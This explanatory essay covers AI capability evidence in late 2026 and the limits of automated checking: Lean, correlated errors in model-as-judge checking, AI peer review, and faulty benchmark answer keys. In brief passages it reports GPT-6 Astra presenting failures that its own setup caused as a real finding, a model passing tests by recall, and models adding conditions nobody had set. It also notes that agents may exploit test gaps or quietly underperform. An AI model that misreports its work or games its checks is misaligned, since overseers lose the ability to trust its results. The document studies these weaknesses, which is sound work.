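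Computing power cannot explain the results either without good judgement about where to look. There are about 500,000 ways to choose two theorems from 1,000 known ones, and more than eight trillion ways to choose five. Combining them into a proof also takes particular arguments in a particular order. Even if limited to texts of 1,000 characters from a 50-symbol alphabet, Calegari's library would contain about 10^1,699 of them. A system that finds a valid proof there must ignore almost all of the texts, and the ability to tell which combinations are promising is a large part of what we call insight in a mathematician.

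These replies don't answer a narrower version of the objection, which is that models may be excellent at combining ideas but depend on people to have written the necessary ones down. Several of the 2026 results fit this quite well, since they draw on decades of human work. Nearly every human proof does too, but mathematicians did at some point invent the concepts that later mathematicians combine. If the objection is right, models will use up the valuable connections in the existing literature and then slow down, unless people or models keep adding to it. The new Unique Games code and the OpenAI result that started Alpöge's work are some evidence that models can add to it.

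Researchers could test this more directly by training a model only on text from before a major discovery and checking whether it makes the discovery. For example, they could test whether a model trained on text up to 1911 can arrive at general relativity. But there is much less text from that period, so the model might fail only because it had too little training data.

### Problems that people had already posed

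The 2026 proofs show that language models can do more than repeat arguments people have already written. They also strongly suggest that models are not limited to the level of ordinary experts, at least in mathematics, because models solved problems that no person had solved, including some that leading specialists had worked on for years.

But people had posed all the problems, and each had an answer that a computer or an established test could check. The Unique Games Conjecture was an important idea before anyone proved it. When Khot proposed it, no program could have assessed its value, which became clear over the following years as other researchers worked out how much would follow if it were true. The models behind these proofs are less than a year old, so it's too early to know whether any of them has proposed something of similar value.

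## Whether progress carries over to work that is hard to check

Most professional work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. A product plan, legal strategy or new line of research can look excellent for months before anyone finds out it was wrong. Forecasters in late 2026 disagree most sharply about this kind of work, because superhuman mathematics and code would have much less effect if models stayed mediocre at everything else.

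People can easily confuse how good models are at work that is hard to check with how fast they are improving at it. The current level matters to a manager deciding whether to give an agent a job this month. Someone forecasting 2028 needs to know the rate of improvement, since a skill that is far behind today may catch up quickly.

### METR's judgement tasks

Besides its long software tasks, METR's November 2026 update included two tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored, and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

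Designing an evaluation is a good example of work that is hard to check, because a bad evaluation runs as smoothly as a good one. It may measure the wrong skill, or contain a shortcut that lets a model pass without having the skill. An experienced researcher has to read the evaluation closely to notice these flaws.

According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to contradict the finding that no evaluation was useful. The most likely explanation is that a design can clear METR's bar by being competent, even if METR wouldn't want to run it.

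The difference between level and rate also explains why the headlines differ. Kinniment and colleagues titled METR's own post with the claim that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", which is about rate, while Newsroom America's headline, that models lag on judgement, is about level. Both can be true. But a change from one verbal grade to another doesn't give a growth rate, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

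The argument-scoring task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. It contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts rate each argument, the model rates the same arguments, and a program compares the ratings. The experts take a long time to rate the arguments, but their ratings can be reused, so scoring another model takes moments.

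Using experts' opinions as the answer key limits what the test can measure. Suppose each expert's rating is the argument's true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Two experts' ratings then have a correlation of 0.5. A model that always gave the true quality would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each expert, so it would predict an expert's ratings better than another expert would. But if the experts share an error, such as overrating arguments for a fashionable view, a model scores higher by copying the error than by rating those arguments correctly.

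In June, METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model was run on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The main evidence was a contest to train a small language model quickly, in which a clock measures the result. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. A faster training run is progress, but it gives little evidence of whether the model had also become better at choosing what to measure.

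### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. Scores show the percentage of items on Epoch's rubric that the work met, and at 100% Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

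The models did better at clearly defined parts of the work, such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much, even when given many examples of Epoch's house style.

GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A reader of the final write-up would see a striking result supported by numbers, and would discover the error only by asking why so many answers were missing.

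In November, Hong tested six models, including two newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are roughly equal, so that index is a poor guide to how well models do this kind of work.

Models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people. This makes the other weaknesses harder to fix, because a model that can't pick the better of two drafts gains little from writing several.

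If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading public model cut the share of requirements it missed from 35% to 18% between reports published three weeks apart, while OpenAI's did not improve on average. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping mastered tasks makes sense for a test of what remains to be done, but it keeps scores low even as models take over more of the work.

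An average score is also a poor measure of how much work is usable. Suppose a job has ten requirements, the employer needs all ten met, and the model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and some matter more than others. But the table shows how an employer could get almost no usable work while average scores rise steadily, and then get a lot of it within a short time. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that work at the 65% level helps explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark results.

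Software has the same gap between a good score and acceptable work. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's changes to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Maintainers care whether a change passes the tests, but also whether it fits the rest of the program and whether other people will be able to work on it later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% when it was introduced in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. That is low for a field in which labs have trained models so heavily. The benchmark is too new to show how quickly models are improving on it, and if Cognition's grading captures maintainers' judgement well, labs will be able to use that grading to train models.

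### Tasks set by OpenAI's staff

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. A second post with the same main title (November 2026) describes where the performance of OpenAI's agents remains uneven.

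The "intern" looks less reliable in the November figures. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The two posts are compatible, because an agent can complete some jobs that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take a few hours.

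These results fit poorly with the idea that how easily work can be checked determines whether models can do it. Engineers can test and time inference code, and Lambert expects agents to become superhuman at much of that engineering. Deciding whether a training run is healthy seems to need more judgement, but it is also a narrow, recurring job, so familiarity with a task may matter as much as having an automatic check.

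### What a 33-fold gap measures

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. To measure the difference, Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR time horizons at 80% success, then compared these with the horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

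The ratios are larger if the comparison uses the best model available on 1 September. Naam estimates its benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam concludes that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

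The two kinds of horizon differ in several ways besides how realistic the tasks are. Naam's essay addresses three objections from critics, including that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a file or the request is based on a mistake. Even a few such tasks have a large effect on the 80% horizon. The table uses METR's formula for an agent whose 50% horizon would be 256 minutes if every task were possible.

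| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 256 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 10% | 188 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 15% | 156 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 20% | 126 minutes | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it does that well only on very short tasks. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by a factor of almost seven even though its ability hasn't changed, while its 50% horizon falls by less than half.

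A comparison at a 50% success rate is therefore more robust. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, a working week. If OpenAI's staff were using models of similar ability, the gap is about twentyfold, which is smaller than Naam's ratio but still very large.

Familiarity with the project may explain some of the remaining gap. METR times people who are new to a project and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take. A change that takes a newcomer an hour might take an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes. If OpenAI measures its tasks by the time its own staff would need, familiarity alone could produce a fivefold difference. Ordinary timing errors are too small to explain the gap. ErnestScribbler found that a large systematic error could change METR's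 horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would reduce Naam's 33 only to about 14.

Part of the gap also comes from how the work is judged, and this part supports Naam. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can apply, whereas an employee cares whether the whole result is good enough to use. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

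The two horizons therefore measure different things, and METR's chart isn't wrong by a factor of 33. Naam is right that an employer can learn little from a benchmark horizon about how large a job to delegate, but the gap isn't all due to how hard the work is to check. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, partly because models are bad at visual perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, even though the result is easy to check.

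A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and what it means for forecasts depends on how fast horizons on real work are doubling. They are 18 months behind the benchmarks if they also double every 3.6 months, but five years behind and falling further back if they double once a year. The METR trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling between June and October, so four months of company data are weak evidence about which rate is right. Employees may also give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

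METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but from different starting points. This suggests that progress in the weaker domains is delayed rather than permanently limited, at least for work that researchers can turn into scored tasks.

### Behind, but improving

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argued that sceptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. He thinks AI is just a couple of years behind on work that is harder to verify. He also thinks four more years of existing trends would likely make it superhuman at many such tasks, and that a more efficient way of learning could make this happen much sooner.

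Todd's evidence on conceptual reasoning comes from Redwood Research's LMCA. Models have improved steadily on it for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd reports similar results from another Redwood test, in which people graded models' comments on research notes about AI alignment. METR found that models still score arguments less well than people do, but this is consistent with Todd's forecast because METR tested current models and the forecast is about future ones.

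Todd cites a benchmark of research taste in which a model designs experiments to find out, for example, how best to fine-tune another model for a specific task. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less computing power. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. This is useful evidence, but the benchmark tests only the part of research taste that can be checked. The model receives a goal and a way to measure success, whereas a scientist must often decide which goal is worth pursuing.

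Law shows most clearly the difference between how well models perform and how fast they improve. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, built a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of them. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%, which means it still failed about five in six. Todd's two figures seem to come from different versions of the benchmark, so the rise may partly reflect changes to the test.

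Some of Todd's other evidence measures how much people use AI rather than how good its work is. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. On these figures, they earn less than half as much per book as the others. Cheap production could explain much of the growth, although readers do buy some of these books.

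He also quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026 Griffin called most AI output "garbage", but four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced degrees in finance had done in weeks or months. An executive's impressions are weaker evidence than a test with agreed scoring, but Griffin had been a sceptic, and his firm can lose money if the analysis is wrong.

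Readers who took a New York Times quiz preferred AI writing to passages by famous authors more than half the time. The passages were short, so the quiz is weak evidence about whether a model can write a good novel. Todd himself says that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. These skills are also among the hardest to check on his list, so his evidence fits a weaker version of the sceptics' view, in which the difficulty of checking work slows progress but doesn't stop it.

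Todd's evidence doesn't establish why the models are improving. He thinks they generalise from tasks that are easy to verify to tasks that are harder to verify. But labs can also use rubrics or human ratings to train models directly on law, finance and writing. If direct training explains most of the gains, each new kind of work will need its own graders and examples, and skills that nobody has worked out how to grade will lag. Those skills should improve too if the gains come from generalisation.

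Todd's faster scenario depends on finding a more efficient learning algorithm. He thinks this could take as little as a year, because the search is probably a verifiable task. A program can measure whether a new algorithm learns mathematics from fewer examples. But checking whether it also improves strategic judgement requires a good test of strategic judgement, and the shortage of such tests is why progress on that kind of work was uncertain in the first place.

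### Persuasion and diagnosis

Models have surpassed skilled people at some work outside mathematics and code. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Persuasion is a social skill, but it is fairly easy to check because a researcher can ask people's opinions before and after a conversation, or count the money they give, and can run thousands of conversations at once. It therefore has most of the properties that Wei says make a task easy to verify, even though the results come from people rather than a program. The finding is strong evidence against the view that models can surpass people only in formal subjects, but much weaker evidence against Wei's law. It also doesn't extend to relationships in which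 trust takes years to build or lose.

Diagnosis is a harder test of judgement, because a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study, published in *Science* that month, that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. The cases were interactive, so both had to request information.

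| Cases | AI system correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

By Microsoft's figures, the AI led the physicians by 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the more typical ones. But the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would call in a specialist for a rare disease. The study doesn't show that the system would beat a specialist.

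Each simulated case also had a known diagnosis, which made the answers easy to mark. A doctor treating a new patient may have to wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and the patient may leave out an important symptom. The same diagnosis can therefore be much harder to check in the clinic than in a study. If skill learned from solved cases carries over to new patients, developers can use old records to improve a model's medical judgement without waiting for new outcomes. The same approach may work wherever organisations have kept good records of outcomes.

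### What a better-than-expert model would score

Some of these tests could show that a model has better judgement than any person, but on others such a model would score no higher than a competent employee.

| Test | What determines the score | Could it reveal superhuman judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual arguments | Agreement with experts' ratings | Partly, unless the experts share a mistake |
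| Evaluation design | METR researchers' opinions | Only if the researchers recognise the better idea |
| Epoch's work tasks | Items in an employee's rubric | No, because full marks mean the work is acceptable |
| Experiment design | Performance for the computing power used | Yes, for that kind of experiment |
| Persuasion | Changed opinions or money given | Yes |
| Diagnosis | A diagnosis that doctors have already established | Yes, if the best specialists also take part |

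The tests that could show clearly superhuman ability depend on real-world outcomes, so researchers can run them only when the outcome is already known or arrives quickly. Most other tests depend on what experts already recognise as good. A model whose research proposals were better than any expert's might get low marks for years if its graders misunderstood them. A model might also get high marks for proposals that only looked good. To find out whether the graders were right, researchers would have to carry out both low-rated and high-rated proposals and compare the results.

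## Whether machines can take over the checking

If human graders can miss ideas better than their own, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion would be valuable. Mathematicians already have one in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so formal proof is the strongest case for leaving the checking to machines.

### What Lean settles

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, meaning a description of what would count as a proof of it, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying that function to a proof of A gives a proof of B. If someone supplies a proof of C instead, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step. Long proofs contain enormous numbers of such steps, and Lean checks them all.

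Lean has a small program at its centre, the kernel, and a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. The software that helps people and models write proofs can therefore be complicated and have bugs, and a model can guess wildly. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel, so a false proof would have to get past a bug in each one. These checks could let mathematicians certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

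Authors can still leave gaps, because Lean lets them assume a statement without proving it, either as an axiom or with the placeholder "sorry". A reader can use Lean to list everything a theorem assumes, and most mathematics needs only three standard axioms.

It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and an engineer represents the balance as a natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean will accept a proof that the balance is never negative, but only because natural numbers can't be negative. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the software prevents overdrafts. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is just as useless, because any conclusion follows from them.

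A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but not the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is a few lines long, and mathematicians have already examined the definitions it uses from Mathlib, Lean's main library. For a claim such as "this operating system never leaks a password", the definition of a leak could be long and contain mistakes.

Lean also doesn't show why a theorem is true. Someone who only needs the result can ignore this, but mathematicians want the idea behind the proof so that they can use it elsewhere. Models can help them extract that idea, but a person still has to understand it.

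### A second model

Most work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so developers often ask another model to check it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If the checking model misses 20% of errors, 20 wrong answers get through, or 2% of the total. But if the checker makes the same mistake as the first model on half of the wrong answers, it misses all 50 of those and 20% of the other 50, so 60 get through, or 6%.

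The user might not notice the difference. Suppose the checker also wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers, or 45. It then flags 125 answers in total without the shared blind spot but only 85 with it, so the batch with three times as many undetected errors looks cleaner.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

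share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, that share rises to 5%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose parameters are publicly available and found a typical correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. Using that value for ρ in this example, both models accept 2.1% of false claims, about four times the figure for unrelated errors.

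Choosing a checker from a different family of models helped little. In one version of the experiment, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, using different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version that share rose slightly. These models were weaker than the best private ones, so the figures may not apply to those.

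Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. But the test can't catch a model that answers yes only to "larger", because its answers are consistent even though they are wrong. Training models to be consistent can therefore make their remaining errors harder to find.

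Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The usual formula for this equivalent number is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. At that correlation, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on about 5% of the items, whereas they would all have been wrong on almost none if their errors had been independent.

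*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives more hopeful figures. When three frontier models checked research and coding work against rubrics, their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. But a low overlap doesn't prove that errors are independent. If two checkers each independently made mistakes on 20% of items, both would be wrong on about 11% of the items that at least one got wrong.

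Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that when one AI evaluates another, there is no outside standard of truth, so an error that both learned in training can go undetected. This objection is strong against a checker that only reads an answer and gives an opinion, but much weaker against one that can run a calculation or open the cited source.

### Finding planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, altering some passages and deleting others. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

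All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had, because researchers can measure many things and report only the ones that support their hypothesis.

GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, and somebody would have to decide which comments mattered. Many may have been right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

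In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. Most AI systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and the best reviewers caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. But three frontier models with the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points, so an AI review means little unless we know which AI did it.

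Tools helped when they gave a model an ability or information it lacked. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which has to retrieve and read the papers an author cites, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

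It is less clear how much it helps to have a different model do the checking. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. One review by Claude in a new session and one by another company's model together caught 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 43%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited.

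Human reviewers miss a lot too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, or 29%. The papers and errors were different, so this doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people, but 71% looks respectable by comparison. The same survey describes an agent and a human audit that agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides. Agents that reviewed 72 student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

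When several models review the same work, the errors they catch also depend on how a team combines their verdicts. A majority vote discards an objection that only one model raises, even if that model is right. Following up every objection preserves the benefit of using different models but produces more false alarms. Neither method catches an error that no model notices.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should produce evidence that others can check, rather than predict the score a human reviewer would give. A model that predicts those scores perfectly will repeat the reviewers' mistakes, while rerunning a calculation can reveal an error in the paper that all of them missed.

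### Wrong answer keys

When people check a model against a known answer, they assume that the answer is right. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right in a single run, for under $3 each on average. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the experts' solutions to these problems contained subtle errors and that GPT-6 Astra's answers were all correct.

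Here the model was effectively checking the people, and doing it well. But people look again when they see a disagreement, and people and models can also share blind spots. If an expert and the model had made the same mistake, the researchers would have marked the answer correct and probably never found out.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found many more faulty answer keys. For the study, physicists examined six benchmarks on which models had seemed to struggle. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the physicists corrected the grading and dropped flawed questions, leaving 116 of the original 202.

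On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the model for only four of the 152 failures they examined. In one case, the grading program had rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. But for most of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right.

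Software tests can accept faulty programs and reject correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59% of them. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so correct programs without it failed. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

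Some successes on the benchmark were also misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning contained information from the software's release notes, which helped it guess a requirement missing from the description. Passing a test doesn't show whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, while a separate review by engineers identified 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

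A reviewer can catch a missing test, like the deleted passages in Litvak's papers, only by noticing that something isn't there. Models seem worse at this than at finding mistakes in what is there. This is a serious weakness in a checker, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find any gap in the tests.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

People are least likely to check work that looks easy, so they need models to get easy questions right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models' error rates on the test don't represent ordinary use.

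The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model has to answer each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 86% of the groups.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were random, it would have about a 70% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. The actual figure was 92%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. It is therefore more dependable on the other questions, but asking again and seeing whether the answer changes would catch few of its errors.

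Asking another model wouldn't always help either. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, though they rarely failed the other three versions. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text.

People and models found different questions difficult. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, where models were weak. On the final set, a single person answered about 91% of the questions correctly, fewer than the best models. That person could still be a more useful second checker than another model, because a person is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first model.

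People would also have less to check if models reported that they had no answer instead of guessing. On Artificial Analysis's factual test in autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 800 out of 1,000 questions. If one guesses wrong on 59% of the other 200, 118 of its 918 answers are wrong, or about 13%. If the other guesses wrong on only 4%, eight of its 808 answers are wrong, or about 1%. Both know the same number of answers, but the more cautious model's answers need much less checking.

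A checker can also stop small errors from compounding over a long task. The table shows Liang's agent, which gets each step right 99% of the time, with a checker added after every step. It uses the miss rates from the example of 1,000 answers and assumes that the agent correctly fixes every error the checker finds.

| Checker | Errors remaining per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
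| None | 1% | 37% |
| Misses 20% of errors | 0.2% | 82% |
| Also shares the agent's blind spot on half of the errors | 0.6% | 55% |
| Misses nothing | 0% | 100% |

An independent checker makes long tasks much more practical, but a blind spot that the checker shares with the agent removes more than half of the benefit. These calculations assume the agent is trying to do the work well, but a model can do worse work than it is capable of without reporting it.

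### What this leaves for people

Machines can do much of the work of checking whether a result is correct. Lean can check formal proofs, and ordinary code can check many calculations. AI reviewers now catch most planted errors at very low cost, though they still miss omissions and errors that the models share. Some mistakes leave no trace in the finished work. If a laboratory freezer failed overnight and spoiled the samples, no reviewer could tell from a paper that didn't mention it.

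Checking whether a result is what somebody wanted is harder for a machine. A model can point out that the bank's theorem doesn't allow for debt, but the bank has to decide whether that matters. In the rubric study, models sometimes accepted partial evidence as enough or added conditions nobody had set, even when the requirements were written down. Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked to propose new physics problems focus too much on details that people may find uninteresting. Models may get better at predicting what people want, but those people still decide whether the prediction is right.

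A machine can't take responsibility for a result, but it can help the people who do. Liu and colleagues propose recording which parts of an AI system's reasoning people have checked, and who checked them, so that later users don't have to start again.

An organisation can also test its own AI checker with planted errors. At 30 cents a paper, it could run the test often, and a manager could use the results to decide which work to sign without reading all of it. The organisation would need to repeat the test for each new model and each kind of work, and the test would measure only how well the checker finds the kinds of error that people thought to plant.
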